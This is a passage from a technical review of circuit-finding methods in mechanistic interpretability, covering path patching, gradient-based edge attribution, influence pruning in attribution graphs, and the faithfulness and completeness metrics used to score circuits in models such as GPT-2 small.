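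Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first treated all paths through one head as unimportant, repeated this for every head, and ranked the heads by how much the output distribution changed. They then built up a set of important heads from the top of the ranking. The hypothesis recovers 72.8% with only heads 9.1 and 8.8 in the set, and 98.0% with eight heads. The MLPs count as important throughout, so these figures concern only the heads. Because the ranking comes from single-head tests, this procedure could miss heads that matter only in combination, and the researchers expect better search methods to improve on it.

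The set is small partly because every counterfactual input contains another number. Adding random noise to the number instead makes heads 5.6 and 6.1 look important too. Corrupting the input with noise lowers the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1, while patching in a different number leaves it at about 88%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help detect that a number is present. Swapping one number for another keeps a number present, so the experiment detects only heads that depend on which number it is.

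### Patching two paths to follow one component

A component can affect the output by more than one route, so measuring what it receives from an earlier component may require patching several paths at once. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) does this for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small gives years after 32 far more probability than the rest, and the gap averages 81.7 percentage points over 10,000 such prompts. The counterfactual input is the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, which makes the components that depend on the year favour answers that are too early.

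Working backwards from the output, Hanna and colleagues found that MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head had the largest direct effects. They then looked for the components that feed those MLPs. MLP 10 affects the output both directly and through MLP 11. To find out what attention layer 10 contributes through MLP 10, they patched two paths together:

- attention 10 → MLP 10 → output
- attention 10 → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → output

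Patching only one of these would miss part of the contribution. Replacing the attention layer's output everywhere would add effects that bypass MLP 10.

The search found a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the task, made up of four MLPs and seven attention heads. When only the circuit's paths received the original sentence, the gap between right and wrong years was 72.7 points, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the full model's performance. When they did the reverse, giving the circuit counterfactual input and everything else the original sentence, the gap became −36.6 points. The model now favoured wrong years, which shows that the circuit is necessary as well as largely sufficient.

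Patching paths also shows differences between components that a list of components would not. Patching MLP 8's direct path to the output lowers performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the later MLPs lowers it by 39%, so MLP 8 affects the output mostly through other MLPs. MLP 10 affects the output mostly directly, with corresponding drops of 56% and 16%.

Within MLP 10, the effect is spread over many neurons. No single neuron computes "greater than", but the ten most important together produce a rough version of it. Patching all ten at once had the same direct effect on the output as the sum of their separately measured direct effects. This would be expected when almost nothing nonlinear lies between the neurons and the output. Testing paths together matters more when they pass through further layers.

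### Describing a set that nobody could list

The figure of nearly 17 million paths for GPT-2 small counts only whole blocks. With heads counted separately, a path has 13 options at each attention block (any of the 12 heads, or skipping the block) and two at each MLP (passing through it or skipping it). Each of the 12 layers therefore multiplies the number of paths by 26, for a total of about 10¹⁷ before distinguishing token positions.

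Even a list of only the strong paths is too long to print. In OLMo models with about a billion parameters, *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) followed only the routes with the greatest attention and kept the paths that ranked the answer among the top 100 tokens. This still left up to about a thousand paths per token.

Path patching can test a set of paths without listing them. The software only has to track which of each component's inputs come from the original run and which come from the counterfactual run, so researchers can specify a set by a rule, such as "all paths through heads 9.1 and 8.8" or "from the current token through any first-layer head to the query of an induction head". They choose the level of detail beforehand by rewriting the graph without changing its output, for example by splitting an attention layer into heads, a text into tokens, or an activation into one direction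 and the remainder.

Papers usually present the result as a diagram of stages with one percentage for the whole. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses path patching to study how GPT-2 Medium answers questions about the colour of one of several objects. It describes the circuit in three steps: some heads detect that the text mentions an object twice, others collect information about the question, and "mover" heads copy the right colour to the output. The description is short, although many heads in the last third of the model contribute to the copying. It also made it possible to compare tasks. Of the 32 heads most important for the colour questions, 25 were also among the most important for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

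However, a single number for a set of components cannot show which members carry the effect or how they depend on each other, as Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slaying the Hydra*. The same is true of a set of paths. A rule that covers a million paths may score 90% because of a thousand of them, and the reader could not tell this from the score.

### Cheaper searches and larger models since 2023

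Many researchers now use "path patching" in a narrower sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as replacing the value on a single edge and measuring the change in the output. ACDC, an automatic method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests edges this way, working backwards from the output, and discards each edge whose effect is below a threshold. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise scores one pair of attention heads at a time. These methods build their final set of connections from tests of individual connections.

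An edge also belongs to many paths, so its score mixes their effects. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) therefore isolates complete paths. The researchers compute how removing a path's first step changes the next component's output, pass only that change to the following component, and continue to the end. Because they cannot try every path, they start from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. With counterfactual inputs, the method was among the best in a public benchmark on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen2.5, which has more layers, it did only a little better than random selection. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search finds too few edges in larger models. Applying a threshold to each path separately also works poorly for distributed effects, because it discards weak paths even when their combined effect is large.

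The main practical objection to path patching is the amount of computation it requires. To find a circuit, researchers have to run the model again for each candidate component, then repeat the search for each component they find. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search by first discarding heads that a faster pruning method rates as unimportant. One of its two pruning scores depends on how much a head's activations differ between original and counterfactual inputs. Pruning removes 56% of the heads on average, and path patching on the remainder takes 60% to 93% less computation. The resulting circuits recover 70% of the original performance on average, compared with 76% for the full search. On GPT-2 small, they contain about 78% of the heads the full search finds. On Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap ranges from 40% to 74% depending on the task.

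Such savings matter because models have grown. The largest model in the 2023 paper had 1.5 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports path patching on Gemma-2-2B, because patching Llama-3.1-70B would have taken too much computation. Testing a narrow hypothesis is feasible on larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies path patching to Gemma-3-27B to test one route for information about a rhyme, from the last word of a line, through selected attention heads, to the line break and on to the output. The model followed the counterfactual rhyme 44% to 57% of the time with five to nine heads in the set, but only 32% of the time with fifteen. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but it suggests that adding heads to a set can weaken the effect, which scores for single heads would not have predicted.

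Testing every possible set is infeasible, since 144 heads alone form more than 10⁴³ sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program to find the sets worth testing. It patches large random sets of heads, raises the chance of drawing heads that belong to high-scoring sets, and gradually shrinks the sets. On GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave better circuits than training on one head at a time. But because the program chooses heads rather than paths, it cannot separate a head's direct effect from its effects through later layers. Hanna and colleagues did separate these effects for MLP 8.

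## The case for ranking edges and showing the strongest

Path patching can only test a hypothesis the researcher already has. Researchers who don't know how a model produces an answer, or who want to study thousands of answers, need a way to start without one. Most of them compute an attribution score for every edge, which estimates how much the edge contributes to the output, and show the edges that rank highest.

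Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argue for this approach on the grounds that models often use unanticipated mechanisms that researchers would not think to test. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to predict people's professions from texts in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so no labelled example could separate the two signals. A person could still read through the high-scoring features and remove those about gender. Marks and colleagues also ran their method on thousands of behaviours that a clustering program had selected, such as predicting the comma in a date.

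### A gradient in place of thousands of runs

Ranking is also cheap. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, and patching them one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. In 2023 Nanda proposed edge attribution patching, which estimates all these effects at once. As Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, set it out, the score of an edge from component u to component v is

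score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ is the output of u on the original input and z′ᵤ its output on the counterfactual input. L is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of that loss at the input of v, the rate at which the loss changes as that input changes. Suppose u outputs a single number, which is 5 on the original input and 2 on the counterfactual one, and the gradient is −0.4. The score is (2 − 5) × (−0.4) = 1.2, so patching this edge should raise the loss by about 1.2.

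The calculation takes one forward pass on each input and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for every component at once. An edge weight in an attribution graph is a similar product with zero as the counterfactual value, but it is exact because the local replacement model is linear between features. In the original model, the score extrapolates from the slope at a single point, and that slope can be misleading.

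Suppose the loss is 3 − z when z is below 3, and zero otherwise. The original value of z is 5 and the counterfactual value is 1, so patching raises the loss from 0 to 2. But the gradient at z = 5 is zero, so the edge gets a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues correct this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of input tokens. They average the gradient over m points on the straight line between the two inputs:

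score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual inputs. In the example, let z be the input and m be 5. The points are then 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5, and the gradient is −1 at the first two and zero at the others. The average gradient is −0.4, so the score is (1 − 5) × (−0.4) = 1.6, which is much closer to the true effect of 2. More points would bring it closer, but Hanna and colleagues found five enough in practice.

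The correction also allows a more general loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's whole output distribution has moved from the original. The plain method cannot use this loss because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the original input, so its gradient there is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured their faithfulness. This is the share of the model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries counterfactual values. Integrated gradients matched or beat plain gradients on all six tasks when both used the task's own measure. For completing "Tirana, the capital of", integrated gradients scored at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. For the sentences about Mary and John, however, circuits from both gradient approximations levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits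 built from exact patching effects soon passed 0.8.

Plain gradients failed worst on a subject-verb agreement task. Their circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no complete route from the input, so nothing was left once the researchers removed the components without inputs. Faithfulness stayed at zero until the circuit had 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which is necessary for this task. Marks and colleagues also found that plain gradients underestimate effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, and they too switched to integrated gradients.

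*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeats, is typical of current practice. It scores each attention head and MLP with five-step integrated gradients, averages the scores over 500 pairs of inputs, and ranks the components by absolute value. It then adds components to the circuit, starting with the highest ranked, until the circuit is 85% faithful. Software has made such searches routine, and one library, *CircuitKIT* (2026), offers thirteen algorithms for finding circuits.

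### Influence along every route

The gradient at v runs through the rest of the model, so an edge attribution patching score already takes later steps into account. But an edge in an attribution graph gives only the direct effect of one node on another, so a feature with no strong edge to the output may still matter because it drives features that have one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by indirect influence, which adds up a node's effects along every path to the output.

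They take the absolute values of all edge weights and, as for supernodes, scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-step routes, a further multiplication gives the three-step routes, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

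where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. The row of B for an output gives each node's influence on it. When the graph has several candidate outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability of each output.

An example graph has an input node e, two features f₁ and f₂, and an output node. The output node gets 0.6 of its input from f₁, 0.3 from f₂ and 0.1 directly from e. Feature f₂ gets half its input from f₁ and half from e, and f₁ gets all of its input from e.

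| Node | Routes to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.6 directly, 0.3 × 0.5 through f₂ | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.3 directly | 0.30 |
| e | 0.1 directly, 0.6 × 1 through f₁, 0.3 × 0.5 through f₂, 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 through f₁ and then f₂ | 1.00 |

The input e has the weakest direct edge to the output but the greatest influence, because every route begins there. The influences add up to 2.05 rather than 1 because a route through several nodes counts towards the influence of each one.

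### Pruning by cumulative influence

Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative cut-off, rather than keeping the top hundred nodes or every node above a fixed score. They sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top for as long as the running total stays within 80% of the sum. In the small graph, e and f₁ together account for 1.75 of the total influence of 2.05, or 85%, so a 90% limit would keep those two and drop f₂.

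Next, the program recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying the share of its target's input that it supplies by the target's influence. In the full example, the edge from f₁ to f₂ scores 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, while the edge from f₁ to the output scores 0.6. The program then keeps edges from strongest to weakest until they account for 98% of the total score.

This procedure cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, as mentioned earlier. The first step probably removes most of the edges, because removing nine nodes in ten removes about 99% of the possible pairs.

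Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and these thresholds strongly affect the size of the graph. When the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG", the standard limit of 80% leaves 55 nodes in the graph. A limit of 95% leaves 236 and raises the completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for, from 0.70 to 0.87. The extra 15 points of influence are therefore spread over 181 more nodes, each weak.

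For long prompts, the program builds only part of the graph. It starts at the output, repeatedly computes the incoming edges of the nodes that currently look most influential, and stops at a set number of nodes.

To check the influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did. For pairs of features, they also compared the first feature's influence on the second with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72.

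That is good evidence that the ranking puts individual features in roughly the right order. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because attention stayed frozen, as in the supernode experiments. The ablations also removed only one feature at a time, so they could not show whether the lowest-ranked features matter as a group.

### Promoting and suppressing

Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores gives an edge that promotes the answer the same rank as an equally strong edge that suppresses it. Hanna and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a circuit made of the edges with the highest signed scores would perform better but leave out important components that work against the answer.

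Influence scores have no sign, which is still a real loss when a score adds up many routes. Suppose a feature raises the answer's logit by 3 along one route and lowers it by 3 along another. Removing the feature leaves the logit unchanged, yet both routes add to its influence and it may rank near the top. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but then a feature that only suppresses gets no influence. A diagram can show the sign of each edge it keeps.

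Attribution graphs can also miss suppression because they contain only active features. A feature that others have fully suppressed does not appear, even if its inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find such cases, Ameisen and colleagues compare prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and look for features active in only one of the two.

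### Edges averaged over many prompts

One could rank edges across prompts by their virtual weight V, which measures how strongly one feature's output feeds another's input through the residual stream and is the same on every prompt. But millions of features share that stream, and many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. They checked about 150 million tokens and found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

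Their remedy is to weight V by how the two features behave on real text. The simpler version, expected residual attribution, multiplies V by the source's average activation, counting only the tokens on which the target is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

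TWERA(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of source and target, and E is the average over all tokens. Suppose the target has activation 3 on one token, 1 on another and zero elsewhere. Two sources each have a virtual weight of 0.5 to it. The first has activation 4 on the token where the target has 3, and is otherwise inactive. Its TWERA is 0.5 × (4 × 3) / (3 + 1) = 1.5. The second is active only where the target is not, so its TWERA is zero. When Ameisen and colleagues re-ranked the connections of a feature for naming games, many unrelated concepts disappeared from the top, while a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee stayed.

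The averages have faults too. Some connections with tiny virtual weights get a high TWERA because the two features often occur together. The averages also underrate inhibition. If a source always suppresses its target completely, the two are never active together, so the product aᵢaⱼ is always zero and even the strongest possible suppression gets a score of zero. TWERA leaves out everything that attention heads carry between positions.

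Averaging can also cancel effects in gradient rankings. Marks and colleagues average a feature's signed effects over the examples before thresholding the absolute value. An edge that promotes the answer on half the prompts and suppresses it equally on the other half would average to zero, although it matters on all of them.

### Weak edges below the cut

The main objection to ranking, as to thresholds on single paths, is that it can drop many weak edges that matter together. If an output has five incoming edges of 0.1 and a hundred of 0.005, the weak edges supply half of its input, but a diagram of every edge above 0.01 would show only the five strong ones.

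Defenders of ranking can reply that a cumulative cutoff takes the total effect into account, because it keeps the strongest edges until they make up a set share of that total. With a limit of 98%, it would keep the five strong edges and 96 of the weak ones. This answers the objection where effects add up, but a diagram with 101 edges is no longer easy to read. A limit of 80% would keep only 60 of the weak edges, and the choice of which 60 would be arbitrary because all hundred are equally strong.

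In practice, researchers who want a readable diagram remove much more. In the study by Marks and colleagues, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Their measure ignores the first third of each circuit, which mostly handles particular words. To label every node by hand in one version of the task, they raised the threshold until 86 and 223 nodes remained, respectively. These circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The diagrams are understandable, with some features detecting whether the subject is plural and others promoting matching verbs, but most of the performance depends on nodes that the diagrams leave out.

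Rankings that take little compute have also failed. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models of up to 7 billion parameters choose the right number of closing parentheses in a line of code. They first tried edge attribution patching and similar approximations, but these did not give reasonably faithful circuits, so they went back to patching attention heads one by one. They report this only as a preliminary result, but it fits their main finding that the prediction comes from the combined effect of many components, most of which promote wrong tokens along with the right one. A short list of edges describes such a mechanism poorly, even if its scores are accurate.

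The same study shows that a list of the strongest attention heads can also leave out others that work about as well. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads of Pythia-6.9B in two ways, by how reliably they promote the right token and by the effect of patching them. They took the top five from each ranking and set aside the one head that appeared in both. Amplifying either remaining set of four heads raised accuracy on four closing parentheses from 83% to nearly 100%.

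### Learned rankings

Two methods from 2026 learn which components to keep by testing them in combination. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a score that starts at zero. At each training step, the program draws a random budget k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then runs the model, using each component's weight to blend its normal output with its counterfactual output, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the budget keeps changing, training produces a single ranking from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

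After one step of the simplest kind of training, the scores are equivalent on average to a form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct these scores because it measures each component while many others are partly replaced. Gradient methods that perform poorly differ from the learned ranking mainly on MLPs and very little on attention heads. This is consistent with the trouble plain gradients have with the first MLP.

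The method ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of ways to find circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so circuits that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that suppress it. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose rankings account for interactions between components. Arora and colleagues also counted how often a circuit favours the right answer, giving small circuits more weight. Their method was sometimes better than integrated gradients on that measure and sometimes slightly worse, depending on the type of component.

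*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small. The program starts with the 3,000 edges that integrated gradients ranks highest. It removes up to 30 at a time, re-scoring the rest after each choice so it can avoid removing two edges that matter only together. After training on twelve behaviours, it also found faithful circuits for seven new ones.

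Taking the same number of edges from the top of a plain ranking would leave out between 30% and 50% of the edges the program keeps. Deleting these edges lowers faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours, but this is expected because they make up so much of the circuit. A comparison at equal size is more convincing. The program's circuit is at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges on nine of ten behaviours.

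Khadka also compared both with ACDC, which searches edge by edge. These are the numbers of edges each method needed for a faithfulness of 0.9 on four of the behaviours, with Khadka's measure based on KL divergence:

| Behaviour | Integrated gradients | Khadka's program | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later years ("from 1812 to 18") | 100 | 464 | 84 |
| Mary and John | 1,000 | 1,123 | 211 |
| Multiple choice | 2,000 | 700 | 217 |
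| Simple syllogism | More than 3,000 | 290 | 108 |

Khadka describes behaviours like the syllogism as diffuse, but ACDC needed only 108 edges for the syllogism. A long list can therefore reflect a poor ranking rather than an effect spread over thousands of edges. Khadka blames a weak correlation between the scores and the edges' true effects, citing Hanna and colleagues, but they reported correlations above 0.8, although the order of the edges matched less well. Another likely reason is that each edge in a fixed list is scored with the rest of the model intact, whereas ACDC and Khadka's program evaluate edges after removing others.

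Better selection takes more computation. ACDC used between 3,400 and 20,000 runs of the model per behaviour. Khadka's program used about 2,500, after some 600,000 for training and another 40,000 to adapt it to each new behaviour. Selecting edges from existing scores takes almost no computation, so rankings remain the usual first step. Even Khadka's program starts from one, and it cannot recover an edge ranked outside the first 3,000. Khadka therefore had to leave out induction, where the ranking contained a faithful circuit only once it included about 16,000 edges, half of all those in the model.

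## The case for reporting the share of the effect explained

A ranked list has to be cut off at some point, and a diagram made from it does not show how much of the effect lies below the cutoff. A diagram with nine boxes looks equally complete whether they account for 90% of the effect or 20%. Researchers therefore often report the share of the model's behaviour that the chosen part reproduces or accounts for, either beside a diagram or instead of one.

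Reporting the share of the effect explained is most useful when the effect is widely spread. If five hundred weak edges carry half of the effect, nobody can draw them legibly, but readers can see from a score of 50% that the diagram leaves out the other half. Marks and colleagues labelled readable diagrams by hand, and readers can tell how much these leave out only from the faithfulness of 0.21.

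Reporting the share explained also makes it easier to compare methods. It is hard to judge by eye whether one method's diagram is more complete than another's, or to refute a convincing story about a few features from the diagram alone. Percentages can help readers do both, but only if they measure the same thing, and often they don't.

### Normalised faithfulness

The usual ratio for circuits compares two effects. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define faithfulness as

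f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the counterfactual input. N is the full model. C is the model with counterfactual values everywhere outside the circuit, and ∅ is the model with counterfactual values everywhere. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact. The circuit then scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A circuit with no preference between the two answers has a logit difference of 0 and still scores 0.5, because the baseline is a model that prefers the wrong answer.

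A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means its logit difference equals the full model's. The score has no upper limit, unlike the proportion explained in path patching, which cannot exceed 100%. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help the model do a task, so they consider a score of 1.3 better than 1. For those who want every component that matters, including those that work against the answer, 1.3 is an error of 0.3.

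### Completeness and replacement scores

This ratio is not useful for an attribution graph. The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's outputs on the prompt it was built for, so the ratio would always be 1. The error nodes contain what the transcoder fails to reproduce, and Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on them.

Two scores measure the share of the effect explained. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The rest traces back to error nodes, where tracing stops because they have no inputs.

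Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.80 however long the paths are, but the replacement score falls with every step. On a two-step path, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence traces back to the prompt, and on a four-step path 41% does. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit".

The difference is large in two graphs they published for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone":

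| Graph built with | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The graphs are about equally complete, but per-layer transcoders produce longer paths, with more places for an error to enter. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. As a rough check, paths of those lengths with 80% and 78% accounted for at each step would give replacement scores of 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual ones. A reader can rely on either graph to see what drives a particular feature, but will lose much more of the answer when following it back to the prompt in the per-layer graph.

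Pruning lowers both scores, because the calculation treats the removed nodes as errors. For the acronym "IASG", discussed earlier at two pruning limits, Ameisen and colleagues give results at four:

| Limit on cumulative influence | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (standard) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 12 points, or about one point for every two nodes. Going from 137 to 236 raises it by 4 points, or one for every 25 nodes. Without the completeness scores, a researcher choosing between these graphs could see only that some have more nodes.

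Ameisen and colleagues also used the scores to compare transcoders on 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. The scores can also flag prompts that the method handles badly. In one example, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal to its source, even though the remaining features might make a presentable diagram.

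A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores describe the local replacement model and are computed without intervening in the original. A completeness of 80% does not mean that 80% of the original model's behavior has been explained. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

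The scores also treat the attention patterns as fixed. When asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. In the attribution graph, the answer comes mostly from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". How the model identified 1945 as the right answer depends on attention, and leaving this out of the graph does not lower either score.

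### Diagrams that nobody scored

Ameisen and colleagues gave these scores for pruned graphs but chose not to score their supernode diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting parts such as the features for maths problems. Those omissions would lower a diagram's score.

That is a fair objection to treating the score as a grade, but a weaker reason not to publish one, because without a score readers cannot tell whether the missing part is a routine feature or a second mechanism. Neuronpedia now computes both completeness and replacement scores for groups of features that users choose. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its versions differ in what they count: completeness includes only input from grouped features, and replacement includes only influence that flows through them.

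Ameisen and colleagues suggest studying a family of similar prompts and leaving out the features that are active on all of them. Patching with a well-chosen counterfactual input has a similar effect. If the counterfactual to "36+59=" is another sum, features for maths problems should have nearly the same values on both prompts, so replacing one value with the other changes little. A diagram that omits those features therefore loses little.

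### One score for circuits of every size

A faithfulness score belongs to a circuit of one size, and the researcher chooses the size. Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods rather than single circuits, so they score a method's whole ranking. They build ten circuits, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot faithfulness against size. Two areas on the plot summarise the result:

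CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the edges, from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so the best value is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find the components that make a model do a task well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

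*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding strong suppressing components. Such a method ranks these components near the top, so its small circuits have low faithfulness and its CMD is worse. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to list the components that matter, but if the aim is to find a small circuit that behaves like the model, a circuit full of suppressors has failed and should score worse.

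The size axis is a bigger weakness. A random ordering of edges typically has a faithfulness near 0 with half the model in the circuit, and it must reach 1 with the whole model. The area under a straight line between those two points is 0.25, so, as Arora and colleagues note, a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25. Half of the axis covers circuits that contain more than half of the model, while sizes from 0.1% to 1% cover less than a hundredth of it. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, so every circuit small enough for a person to read falls in a range that hardly affects the score.

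Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed the circuit recognition score (CRS) in 2026 to correct this:

CRS = Σ wⱼ × min(1, f(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the size of the jth circuit and wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. For the benchmark's ten sizes, the weights are almost equal, so CRS is close to a plain average of ten faithfulness scores, each capped at 1. Circuits of up to 1% of the model now supply about 40% of the weight.

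Reporting the share of the effect explained can reverse a comparison. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two rankings of components for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovers part of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other recovers nothing until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, and then overshoots the full model.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early ranking | Late ranking |
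|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

For someone who wants a readable circuit, the early ranking is clearly better, and only CRS puts it first. But because of the cap, a circuit with five times the full model's logit difference contributes as much to CRS as one that matches the model exactly, so CRS needs to be reported with CMD.

In the benchmark's original 2025 results, the form of integrated gradients described earlier did best on average. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 for hard school science questions in the same model. Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. Exact patching of each edge did best on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.49 for the same task in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and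 they note that it measures each edge separately.

One model was trained to carry out a known circuit, so the edges themselves can be checked. Each method's score is roughly the chance that it ranks a real circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit. Integrated gradients scored 0.71, and so did a method that ranks edges by the similarity of vectors, without any intervention. Yet on the same task in GPT-2 small, integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.03 and the similarity method had a CMD of 0.42. These are different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that the method with the better share has found more of the right edges.

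### The ablation changes the task

All of these ratios depend on what happens outside the circuit during the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only some
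- whether to damage a working run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues tested how much this matters on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for sentences about people like Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They measured this by setting each head outside the circuit to its average value at each token position, taken over sentences with three different names.

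Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of nodes, and lower when they ablated at every token position. Patching in values from single sentences instead of averages also gave lower scores, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging over more sentences gave higher scores. Some combinations produced scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions fits their claim best. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

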